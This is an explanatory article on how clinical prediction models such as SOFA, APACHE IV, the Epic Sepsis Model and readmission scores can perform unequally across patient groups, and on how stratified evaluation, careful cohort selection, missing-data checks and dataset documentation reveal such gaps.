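# Unequal Performance of Clinical Prediction Models Across Patient Groups, and How Stratified Evaluation Detects It

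## What clinical prediction models do and how an average can hide failures

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient to estimate the risk of an outcome such as death in intensive care, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs) or an unplanned return to hospital. Some models are point scores that a doctor could add up by hand, while others are machine-learning programs that run inside a hospital's computer system. Hospitals use these models to decide which patients to watch closely, treat early or follow up after discharge.

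A model that does well on average can still miss more cases, raise more false alarms or misestimate risk in some groups of patients. The main way to detect this is stratified evaluation, also called "disaggregated" or "subgroup" evaluation, which measures performance separately in each group. Medicine has a precedent in clinical trials, where the US Food and Drug Administration already requires separate results by race, gender and age (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*).

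### Three kinds of model at work

Intensive care units use severity scores to grade how ill a patient is. For the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, staff grade six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 and add up the grades. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict anything. However, the total is strongly associated with mortality, and researchers often use it to predict death.

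APACHE IV, another severity score, estimates a patient's probability of dying. It uses physiological measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care, existing illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis. According to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), the score's purpose is to compare units after allowing for how ill their patients were. A unit looks good if fewer of its patients die than APACHE IV predicts. An error in the predictions for one group can therefore make hospitals that treat many patients from that group look better or worse than they are.

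Sepsis alerts work on a much shorter timescale. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital record software company Epic Systems, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment for sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested this version at three hospitals in the Boston area. They point out that a higher score means a higher risk but is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. By Epic's own count, reported in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

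Readmission scores estimate a patient's risk of returning to the hospital after discharge. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring*, describe one used at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Software updates the score every four hours from the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, orders and past use of care, and shows it in red, yellow or green on the staff's patient lists. Staff estimated that they could give extra help to about a quarter of discharged patients, so the hospitals set the red threshold to mark the quarter with the highest risk. For a red patient, staff can arrange a clinic visit within seven days, a pharmacist's check of the medications, a phone call within 48 hours or intensive case management.

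A score affects care only if someone acts on it. At Duke, use of the score later declined. In *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) traced the decline to staff turnover, the COVID-19 pandemic and changes in routine. Some case managers had learned which patients the tool marked red and no longer needed the colour to identify them.

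The sepsis and readmission scores take their inputs from the electronic health record, which holds a patient's vital signs, test results, drugs, diagnoses and billing codes. Staff enter these data mainly for patient care and billing, and research is a secondary use. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes such data as often sporadic and noisy.

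Many studies of intensive care models use two public US databases, MIMIC and eICU, with names and other identifiers removed. MIMIC comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV*, covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022. Pollard and colleagues' eICU database covers 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital is not among the 208, so researchers can build a model on one database and test it on the other. Testing a model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use is called external validation. Both databases are free to researchers who take a course on human-subjects research and sign a data agreement.

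### Measuring performance: an invented example

Suppose researchers test a mortality prediction model on 10,000 intensive care stays, of which 1,000 ended in death. Group A accounts for 8,000 stays and group B for 2,000, and the death rate is 10% in each. This rate is realistic, since 11.6% of intensive care patients in an earlier release of MIMIC-IV died in hospital. The model estimates each patient's risk of death and flags patients whose risk is above a threshold, say 20%.

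| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths the model flagged | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Deaths the model missed | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| False alarms | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 40% | 46% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event (here, death) whom the model flags. In group A, the model flags 640 of 800 and misses 160. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags, which is 720 of 7,200 survivors in group A and 180 of 1,800 in group B. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event, which is 640 of 1,360 in group A and 120 of 300 in group B. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models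 to support medical decisions*, consider positive predictive value more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity, because a doctor who sees a flag does not yet know the outcome.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the event is. If only 3.3% of the patients in the example had died, the same sensitivity of 76% and false-positive rate of 10% would give a positive predictive value of about 21%. Sepsis is about that rare among hospital patients, which largely explains why sepsis alerts are so often wrong. At the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

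A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. *Evaluating the predictive strength of the LACE index* tested a simple readmission score with four inputs on about 92,000 hospital episodes. At a threshold of 11 points, the score flagged 5,023 episodes, and 36% of those led to readmission (the positive predictive value). But it caught only 1,795 of the 7,107 readmissions, about a quarter. A threshold of 8 would have caught 3,770, just over half, but it would have flagged 18,201 episodes, with a positive predictive value of 21%.

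No statistical rule can determine which threshold is better. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the harm each kind of error causes. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a patient who has cancer.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For predicting death in intensive care, the 2025 revision of SOFA reached 0.79 and the original 0.77, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. In the invented example, if the flag is treated as the model's whole output and a tie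 counts as half, AUROC is 0.85 in group A, 0.75 in group B and 0.83 overall.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. The sum of all patients' predicted risks is the number of deaths to expect if the model is right. Suppose this sum is 860 in group A and 140 in group B, and 1,000 patients die in total. Overall calibration looks perfect. But if 200 of the deaths were in group B, the ratio of observed to expected deaths there is 1.43, while the model slightly overestimated risk in group A. Many studies report a calibration intercept instead of this ratio. The intercept is the constant that would have to be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to bring the predictions into line with the observed outcomes overall. A positive intercept means that the model underestimated risk.

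Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. The ovarian tumour model had an AUROC of 0.91 in new patients, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it predicted, and its calibration intercept was 0.81. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUROC.

### Why the average hides group B

Overall sensitivity is an average of the group sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the deaths. Group A has 80% of the deaths and group B has 20%, so the overall figure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. A reader who sees only the 76% cannot tell that the model misses two in five deaths in group B, or that these make up a third of all missed deaths.

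The smaller the group, the less its failures affect the average. If group B had only 2% of the deaths, the model could miss every one of them and overall sensitivity would still be above 78%. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example for accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. A system that gets all 90 test cases from one group right and all 10 from another wrong has an accuracy of 90%.

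AUROC can hide failures in a small group even more thoroughly. The 1,000 deaths and 9,000 survivors in the example make nine million pairs, and both patients come from group B in only 360,000 of them, or 4%. If the model ranked group B's patients against each other no better than chance, the overall AUROC would hardly change.

Splitting the results by group does not help much if the measure is poor. Accuracy is 89% in group A and 87% in group B, a gap few readers would worry about. The gap is small because the survivors whom the model correctly did not flag far outnumber the deaths it missed. Even well-chosen measures can disagree. The false-positive rate is the same in both groups here, and in some situations it is impossible to equalise every measure at once.

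### Poor representation, worse performance and unfair decisions

Discussions of unequal performance often confuse three claims about a group of patients: that the data represent it poorly, that the model performs worse for it, and that decisions based on the model treat it unfairly. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Data represent a group poorly when they include too few of its patients or record them less completely or accurately than others. This can make a model worse for that group, but it need not. In the Boston-area sepsis test, Tuttle and colleagues had 77 sepsis cases among Black patients and 775 among white patients. AUROC was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients, although with so few cases the figure for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.93. Patients over 69 had more than half of all the sepsis cases, but their AUROC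 was 0.75, the lowest of any age group. These counts describe the patients in the test, not those on whom Epic developed the model, so they cannot show what caused either result, but they suggest that the number of patients in a group is a poor guide to how well a model performs for it.

Worse performance also does not always lead to unfair decisions. During that test, clinicians never saw the model's scores, so its less accurate ranking of older patients could not affect anyone's care. The same would be true if staff ignored the scores, or if a nurse checked every patient on the ward for sepsis regardless of score. A group with few patients in the data may also be treated fairly, if the model happens to work for that group and staff respond to flags for its patients as they do for others.

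Decisions can be unfair even when a model performs equally well for every group and the data leave no one out. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have equally good records, and a readmission score performs identically in both. If the follow-up clinic does not accept the insurance that most of group B has, flagging patients will help group A but do very little for group B.

The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. Barocas and colleagues cite a system for enrolling patients in an extra-care programme that gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health, which led to a large gap in enrolment. The label, the recorded outcome that developers train and test a model to predict, can cause such a gap. If the label is spending on care and one group receives less care for the same illness, a model can predict spending equally well for both groups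 and still rank that group's sick patients too low.

Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, observe that ranking patients by their risk of readmission does not identify those whom a particular intervention will help. Stratified evaluation directly assesses only how well a model performs. Whether the decisions are fair also depends on what staff do when a model flags a patient and on what each patient is owed.

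### The steps of a stratified evaluation

Evaluators first decide whether they want to establish that a difference between groups exists or to look for its causes, a choice that Barocas and colleagues also put first. They then assemble the data, check who is missing, and choose the groups to compare, the measures, and the threshold. Next they calculate each measure for each group and judge whether chance could explain the differences. They also look for other explanations, such as a group with more severe cases or an unreliable label. If a difference holds up, they try to correct it. Finally, they report the results and repeat the evaluation for as long as the hospital uses the model.

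## Who is included in the evaluation data and what is missing

A stratified evaluation can measure performance only for patients who are in the data, and only as well as their records allow. Evaluators therefore begin by checking which patients the model is for, how many of those patients the data include from each group, and how complete and accurate their records are.

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a benchmark for predicting death in intensive care, using MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston database that covers 2001 to 2012. The benchmark is a set of public programs that select patients, prepare their data and train models, so that researchers can compare new models on the same patients. Several dozen other teams used it without reporting any check of its fairness. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) checked its fairness in *Peeking into a black box*. They rebuilt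 the death-prediction model and tested it on Boston patients, ran it unchanged on patients treated at Stanford in California between 2014 and 2019, and then retrained it on the Stanford data.

### Defining the intended patients

The intended patients are those for whom a hospital would use the model. The benchmark's model uses 17 measurements from the first 48 hours in intensive care, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, to estimate a patient's risk of dying in the hospital. Doctors could use it only for patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, so Harutyunyan's team kept only stays longer than that.

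Requiring a stay of at least 48 hours is consistent, but it excludes many patients. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested the 2025 revision of SOFA on 64,015 first intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, with a median length of 1.9 days. A 48-hour minimum would remove slightly more than half of those stays, including those of every patient who died in the first two days. Results from the remaining patients would be weak evidence of how well a model identifies who needs urgent attention on arrival.

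Some patients a model is meant for never enter the dataset. Ellen and colleagues note that intensive care units turn down older patients more often than younger ones, so even a complete record of admissions omits some patients a doctor might want to score.

### Counting each group through the exclusions

Researchers usually apply several exclusions one after another. One intensive care benchmark, for example, excludes patients under 18 and hospital admissions with more than one intensive care stay or a transfer between units. Rules like these do not mention race, sex or insurance, but they can remove a larger share of one group than of another. Researchers can detect this by counting the patients and events in each group after each step.

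The invented example from the previous section shows what such a count can uncover. Suppose the researchers reached its 8,000 stays in group A and 2,000 in group B as follows:

| Stays left after each step | Group A: stays | Group A: deaths | Group B: stays | Group B: deaths | Group B's share of stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adult stays | 12,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 480 | 25% |
| First stay of each patient | 10,800 | 1,080 | 3,400 | 400 | 24% |
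| Stays longer than 48 hours | 8,800 | 880 | 2,700 | 320 | 23% |
| Complete laboratory results | 8,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 200 | 20% |

The exclusion steps remove half of group B and a third of group A. The last step has the largest effect, removing 26% of group B's remaining stays but only 9% of group A's. Of the group B patients removed at that step, 17% died. In the final data the two groups appear equally likely to die, although group B's death rate was 12% at the start. An evaluator who sees this table can keep the patients with incomplete results and test the model both with and without them.

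Ellen and colleagues counted the stays left after each step of selecting data from MIMIC-IV. Keeping only each adult's first stay reduced the 94,458 stays to 65,366, and removing stays under six hours and those with implausible measurements left 64,015. At each step, they also listed the patients' characteristics and a standardized mean difference, which is the change in an average or a proportion divided by its standard deviation. By convention, a value up to 0.10 means that the step hardly changed the make-up of the data.

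That convention works poorly for small groups. If a group falls from 2% of the patients to 1%, its share has halved, but the standardized mean difference is only 0.08. Plain counts are more informative for these groups.

Whether an evaluation counts patients or stays also affects how well each group is represented. In the Boston data that Röösli and colleagues used, 1,480 Black patients had 2,016 stays and 12,851 white patients had 15,043. Keeping only one stay per patient would remove 27% of the Black patients' stays and 15% of the white patients'. This rule has a good statistical basis, since repeated stays by one person are not independent, but it removes a larger share of the evidence about whichever group returns to intensive care most often.

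### Group sizes and death rates

Once the exclusions are final, evaluators tabulate each group's size and event rate. The table gives Röösli and colleagues' figures for the two hospitals. Medicare is US public insurance for people over 65 or with certain disabilities, and Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes. The death counts are approximations calculated from the numbers of stays and the death rates.

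| | Boston: share of patients | Boston: deaths | Boston: death rate | Stanford: share of patients | Stanford: deaths | Stanford: death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.0% | 1,941 | 12.9% | 52.7% | 292 | 8.7% |
| Black | 8.2% | 185 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 33 | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.1% | 55 | 8.1% | 15.6% | 116 | 11.4% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 68 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 105 | 11.9% |
| Other | 15.2% | 544 | 18.7% | 12.5% | 107 | 13.5% |
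| Medicare | 57.1% | 1,880 | 15.3% | 51.8% | 349 | 10.5% |
| Medicaid | 8.2% | 187 | 10.3% | 15.6% | 104 | 10.3% |
| Private insurance | 31.0% | 645 | 10.2% | 28.2% | 164 | 9.1% |

The Boston data cover 18,094 patients and the Stanford data cover 6,066. The share of Hispanic patients was five times as large at Stanford as in Boston, and the share of Asian patients was nearly six times as large.

The number of deaths limits an evaluation more than the number of patients does, because sensitivity depends only on patients who died. Stanford had 329 Black patients, but only about 33 of their stays ended in death. If the model identified ten of these deaths instead of seven, sensitivity would rise from 21% to 30%.

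Event rates also need checking because a group's rank can differ between hospitals. Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate of any ethnic group in Boston, but a higher rate than white or Black patients at Stanford.

The "other" group, which makes up 15% of patients in the Boston benchmark and has the highest death rate, probably consists mostly of people whose race was not recorded. Röösli and colleagues assigned every patient to one of five ethnic groups. In MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital, Ellen and colleagues found that 14.3% of patients had no known race and only 3.9% were in their "other" group.

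### Missing values

A patient can be in the data and still have very little recorded. Röösli and colleagues counted, for each of the 17 measurements, the share of stays with no value at all in the first 48 hours:

| Measurement | Boston: stays with no value | Stanford: stays with no value |
|---|---|---|
| Capillary refill (how fast colour returns to a pressed fingertip) | 98.1% | 100% |
| Height | 81.0% | 9.7% |
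| Share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes | 70.5% | 43.5% |
| Weight | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Blood acidity (pH) | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory rate | 1.3% | 13.7% |
| Blood glucose | 0.1% | 9.8% |

Even when both hospitals recorded a measurement, they did so at different rates. Boston patients had a mean arterial pressure recorded for 43 of the 48 hours on average, and Stanford patients for 20. A model trained in Boston therefore had one input missing altogether at Stanford and others recorded much less often than in training.

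Röösli and colleagues counted missing values by hospital, not by patient group, so their table cannot show whether, for example, Black patients' records were missing more values than white patients' records in the same hospital. A stratified evaluation needs a count by patient group, with one row for each input and one column for each group. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a study of a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays, counts missing data by race. Most inputs were missing for fewer than 5% of patients overall, but patients of unknown race lacked 17% of their data. Many of them had conditions that made it hard to answer survey questions.

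How researchers handle missing data can matter as much as the gaps themselves. They often fill in a normal value for a missing test, assuming that a doctor who did not order it had no reason to expect an abnormal result. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, which examines blood lactate tests in intensive care patients with sepsis, warns that this probably introduces bias, because the chance of finding an abnormality depends on how often staff test for it. It also cites a 2017 review of 107 risk tools built on electronic records, 49 of which did not account for missing data.

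The SOFA-2 score relies on the assumption that missing measurements are normal. Its liver component uses bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. In MIMIC-IV, 58% of patients had no value for that component on the first day. Ellen and colleagues gave them 0 points, the score for a healthy liver, as the score's developers had done.

Missing tests could affect groups unequally. Suppose that 30% of patients in both group A and group B have a failing liver, and that staff test 60% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of how ill they are. If the score treats untested patients as having normal livers, it misses the failing liver in 12% of group A (30% × 40% untested) and 18% of group B (30% × 60% untested). The patient would then look healthier than they are in 960 of 8,000 stays in group A and 360 of 2,000 in group B. Doctors test more often when they suspect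 a problem, so the score would miss fewer cases in practice, but the losses would still be uneven if suspicion or access to tests differed between the groups.

### Care recorded elsewhere

Some information is missing because health care in the US is fragmented, and a patient's record in one system may show only a small part of the care that patient received. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, measured this in a research network centred on Florida by comparing electronic records with insurance claims, which list visits wherever they took place. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of clinic visits and the percentage of hospital stays that appeared in the records, then averaged the two. If the claims list 10 clinic visits and 2 hospital stays, and the records contain 3 of the visits and 1 of the stays, the result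 is (30% + 50%) / 2 = 40%.

They defined a patient as well captured if this figure was at least 20%, a low threshold. Even so, only a quarter of the 24,043 patients who met a common definition of type 2 diabetes reached it.

Here, 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black patients were well captured, against 20% of white patients, although one might expect disadvantaged patients to have more fragmented records. Insurance accounts for part of this difference. About 40% of Medicaid patients were well captured, but only 11% of Medicare patients were. Among Medicare patients alone, the three groups were much closer, at 13% of Hispanic, 16% of Black and 11% of white patients. The direction of the difference may well vary between health systems, which is a reason to measure it in each dataset.

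Huang and colleagues found that models trained on patients with well-captured records fit patients with poorly captured records worse, so a group with more fragmented records could get worse predictions. Keeping only patients with well-captured records to avoid this problem changes who is in the data. In this cohort, that filter would reduce the white share from 60% to 47% and raise the Hispanic share from 14% to 21%.

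### Conditions nobody wrote down

Gaps also arise in the data from a single hospital. Clinicians manually update the problem list, the part of the electronic record that holds a patient's current and long-term conditions, and it is often incomplete. An evaluator cannot find these omissions by counting blanks, because a patient whose heart failure nobody entered looks the same in the data as a patient without heart failure.

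In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a model that helps emergency department staff decide which patients need care first. It predicts hospital admission, emergency procedures and critical outcomes (death or direct admission to intensive care). Their data covered 61,782 visits by Black and white patients to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. They tested the model twice, with the problem list as it stood when the patient arrived and with the fuller list at the end of the visit. The difference between the two results estimates how much the missing entries reduced the model's performance.

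The list was empty on arrival in about 36% of visits by both Black and white patients. By the end of the visit, it was still empty in 24% of visits by Black patients and 20% by white patients, so staff had filled in the list somewhat more often for white patients.

With the fuller lists, AUROC for predicting admission rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for white patients. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 73% for Black patients and from 61% to 77% for white patients, but false alarms also increased, especially among white patients. The added entries did not explain the largest difference between the groups, which was in predicting emergency procedures. For that outcome, AUROC was 0.74 for Black patients and 0.63 for white patients with the original lists, and 0.78 and 0.66 with the fuller lists.

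Missing entries therefore seem to have weakened this model for everyone without causing much of the racial gap, which here favoured Black patients. However, the list at the end of a visit may include conditions that developed after arrival. The results held when Teeple and colleagues left out additions of sepsis and sudden kidney failure, the two conditions most likely to have done so. The list is also incomplete, perhaps more so for Black patients, who more often left without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) or went home straight from the emergency department. Staff had less chance to update their records, so the study may understate how much is missing from them.

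### Inputs that measure some patients wrongly

A value can also be recorded but wrong, and a table of missing values won't show the error. The best-known example is the pulse oximeter, a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues measured pulse oximeter error by comparing readings with arterial blood samples taken at nearly the same time. They counted how often a reading of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most clinicians, was paired with a blood sample showing a dangerously low value, below 88%. At the University of Michigan this happened in 11.7% of Black patients' readings and 3.6% of white patients'. In data from intensive care units at many other US hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

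Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites a commentary by Michael Lipnick and others that dates the first reports of the problem to nearly 40 years ago. Researchers are still finding new consequences. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, of people whose breathing stops or weakens during sleep. Of the breathing events identified by airflow measurements, scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants.

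The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it issued non-binding draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which is marked "Not for implementation" and will replace guidance from 2013 when final. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test their devices on more people across the range of skin tones, using both objective measurements and a visual scale called the Monk Skin Tone scale, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). It also asks them to combine data from ordinary care with laboratory studies in which volunteers' oxygen levels are lowered under controlled conditions. If a device performs comparably across skin tones, its manufacturer could say so prominently on the label. Lipnick and his co-authors call the draft a great step forward but expect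 unintended harm if the agency does not refine it.

None of this corrects readings that hospitals have already stored, and prediction models use those readings. For example, the lung component of SOFA-2 normally divides the oxygen pressure in an arterial blood sample by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. When there is no such sample, it uses the oximeter reading instead, provided the reading is below 98%. For a patient breathing 50% oxygen whose true saturation is 88% but whose oximeter shows 94%, the ratio is 188 instead of 176. If one of the score's cut-offs lies between those two values, the patient gets a point too few. An error that raises the reading to 98% has a larger effect because the oximeter reading can no longer be used. If there is also no blood sample and no breathing support, the component is missing and scores 0.

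If the dataset includes both oximeter readings and arterial blood oxygen measurements, evaluators can pair each reading with a blood sample taken within a few minutes and compare the oximeter's error across patient groups. Staff draw arterial blood mostly from sicker patients, so the result may not apply to other patients.

### Testing on outside data

The last check is external validation, and the three stages of Röösli and colleagues' study show how much performance can change. Sensitivity is low at every stage because the researchers followed the benchmark and flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 50%.

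| | Boston model on Boston patients | Boston model on Stanford patients | Stanford model on Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Sensitivity | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 66% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
| Medicaid patients, compared with privately insured patients | Worse | No meaningful difference | Worse |

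When the Boston model was applied to Stanford patients, its AUROC fell modestly, but it now flagged only about 120 of the roughly 650 patients who died. Its accuracy still rose because a smaller share of patients died at Stanford. A model that flagged no one would have been 89.8% accurate there. Calibration also worsened, with an average predicted risk of 7.0% when 10.2% of patients died.

Röösli and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to the small share of patients who die. The 50% threshold probably matters at least as much, since few patients have a predicted risk that high. But the threshold cannot explain the gaps between groups, because those appeared in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

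The researchers looked for gaps that a difference in death rates could not explain. In the Boston test, 8.5% of Medicaid patients and 8.3% of privately insured patients died, yet the model was distinctly worse at ranking Medicaid patients by risk. This gap disappeared when the same model ran on Stanford patients, and returned when the researchers retrained it there. The model performed worse for Black patients than for white patients every time. Retraining on local data, a common suggestion when a model performs badly in a new hospital, made that gap larger.

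This last result is also the least certain. The retrained model could be tested only on the Stanford patients held back from training, and 7.3% of the Black patients among them died. Even if the test had included a third of all Black patients' stays, there would have been only about nine deaths. The gap in the Boston model was measured on more data and appeared in two separate sets of patients.

Results for other groups do not fit the explanation that the model performed worse for Black patients because its training data included too few of them. Black patients were 8.2% of the Boston data, more than Hispanic patients (3.1%) and Asian patients (2.4%) combined. Yet on Stanford patients, the Boston model performed slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients. It also performed well for Hispanic patients in Boston, but the Boston cohort had only about 55 Hispanic deaths,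 and Röösli and colleagues link that result to the group's low death rate. Medicaid patients' share of the data was almost twice as large at Stanford as in Boston, but the model trained on Stanford data still performed worse for them than for privately insured patients.

As in the Boston-area sepsis test, the number of patients in a group did not predict how well the model performed for that group, though it does determine how precisely anyone can measure that performance. Röösli and colleagues say that low numbers may partly explain the results for Black patients, and they call for more research into the causes. Less complete records or less accurate measurements could contribute, but testing that would require a table of missing values by group.

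The study also cannot separate the effects of place, time and record-keeping, because the Stanford patients came from a different hospital and a later period, and their records lacked some of the model's inputs. Both hospitals are wealthy teaching hospitals, as the researchers point out, so results from a small rural hospital could be quite different.

### What a dataset's documentation should include

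Evaluators often work with data that others collected, and they can make these checks only if the people who built the dataset kept the necessary information. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents recommendations on this from the international programme STANDING Together. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, data scientists and regulators. A panel of 26 voted on the final wording, and each item needed 70% of the votes. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 concern the documentation that should accompany a dataset, and the other 11 concern its use.

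The documentation should explain where the data came from, how the builders selected patients and how that selection may have affected the mix of groups. It should list the groups present, explain how the builders defined them, and name any group known to be absent, with the reason. Alderman and colleagues prefer that patients report characteristics such as ethnicity themselves. If someone else supplied the information, or if the builders merged categories, the builders should disclose this. The documentation should also give the proportion of patients recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". If users of the Boston benchmark had known how many patients in its "other" group had no group recorded, they could have interpreted that group's high death rate differently.

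The documentation should describe how much data is missing, why, and whether the pattern differs between groups. People in poverty, for example, may be less able to afford travel to appointments and so have more gaps in their records. If the builders filled in missing values, they should explain how and supply the original data. The documentation should also state which devices and software produced each measurement, and describe any known difference in accuracy between groups. Alderman and colleagues give the pulse oximeter as their example. For data collected over many years, the documentation should describe changes in the patients, medical practice and equipment.

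The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them, and Alderman and colleagues say they are meant to prompt inquiry, not to be a checklist. They accept that builders will not always be able to meet every recommendation, and ask builders to explain any omission. Builders who are unsure whether a limitation matters should disclose it.

Alderman and colleagues advise publishing only group totals where individual records would put people at risk. Detailed characteristics can make patients identifiable, particularly when a characteristic is rare or datasets can be linked, and in some countries people can be imprisoned or executed if their sexual orientation is exposed. An evaluator can use totals to see how many patients of each group are in the data, but needs each patient's group, the model's prediction and the outcome to calculate sensitivity or AUROC for a group.

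## Deciding which patient groups to compare

Evaluators can split patients by age, sex, race, insurance or many other attributes, and a model that performs equally well across one split may perform unequally across another. Many evaluators start with already disadvantaged groups because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, worse performance for those groups may compound existing injustices. Each further split leaves fewer events in each group, so the data limit how many groups an evaluation can cover.

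### Choosing the attributes

Hospitals record age and sex for nearly every patient, so almost any evaluation can include them. Race, ethnicity, language and insurance are harder to record but can affect patients' care before a model predicts their risk. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) cites evidence that emergency departments are more likely to give a lower priority to Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid and patients who prefer to speak Spanish. Some emergency department models use the nurse's priority rating as an input, so a patient whose rating is too low may also get a predicted risk that is too low.

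Some patient attributes overlap so much that a performance gap attributed to one may be caused by another. Most Medicare patients are over 65, so a gap between Medicare and privately insured patients may be due to age. Similarly, if a hospital sees most of its Medicaid patients in the emergency department and most of its privately insured patients on planned admissions, a model that works badly in the emergency department will seem to work badly for Medicaid patients. Comparing Medicaid and privately insured patients within each setting would help, but Barocas and colleagues warn that no method easily separates attributes that nearly always occur together.

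Evaluators must also decide whether to group patients by a social category, such as race, or by a measurable property, such as skin tone. Skin tone is the better choice for studying the pulse oximeter's error, because the error depends on skin tone, which varies widely within any racial category. But grouping patients only by skin tone reveals little about the disadvantages people face because of their race.

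### Choosing what to compare each group with

A gap is a difference from something, and the choice of reference changes its size. Suppose the invented example from the first section also had a group C, with 100 deaths, of which the model flagged 90:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 800 | 200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 90% | 77% |
| Gap from the largest group (A) | – | −20 points | +10 points | |
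| Gap from the best group (C) | −10 points | −30 points | – | |
| Gap from all patients | +3 points | −17 points | +13 points | |

The largest group has the most events, so its sensitivity estimate is the most precise. But using it as the reference makes its results the standard, and evaluators may not ask whether the model could do better for that group too.

Comparing each group with all patients has a different drawback because the group is part of its own reference. Group A accounts for 73% of the deaths, so its sensitivity can never be far from the overall figure. Its sensitivity is 3 points higher than the overall figure, but 10 points higher than the 70% for everyone outside group A.

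The model's performance on its best group shows what it can achieve for at least some patients. Barocas and colleagues note that reporting results relative to the best group makes the size of a gap easier to grasp, particularly if the report gives error rates instead of success rates. The model misses 40% of deaths in group B and 10% in group C, so a patient who dies is four times as likely to be missed in group B as in group C.

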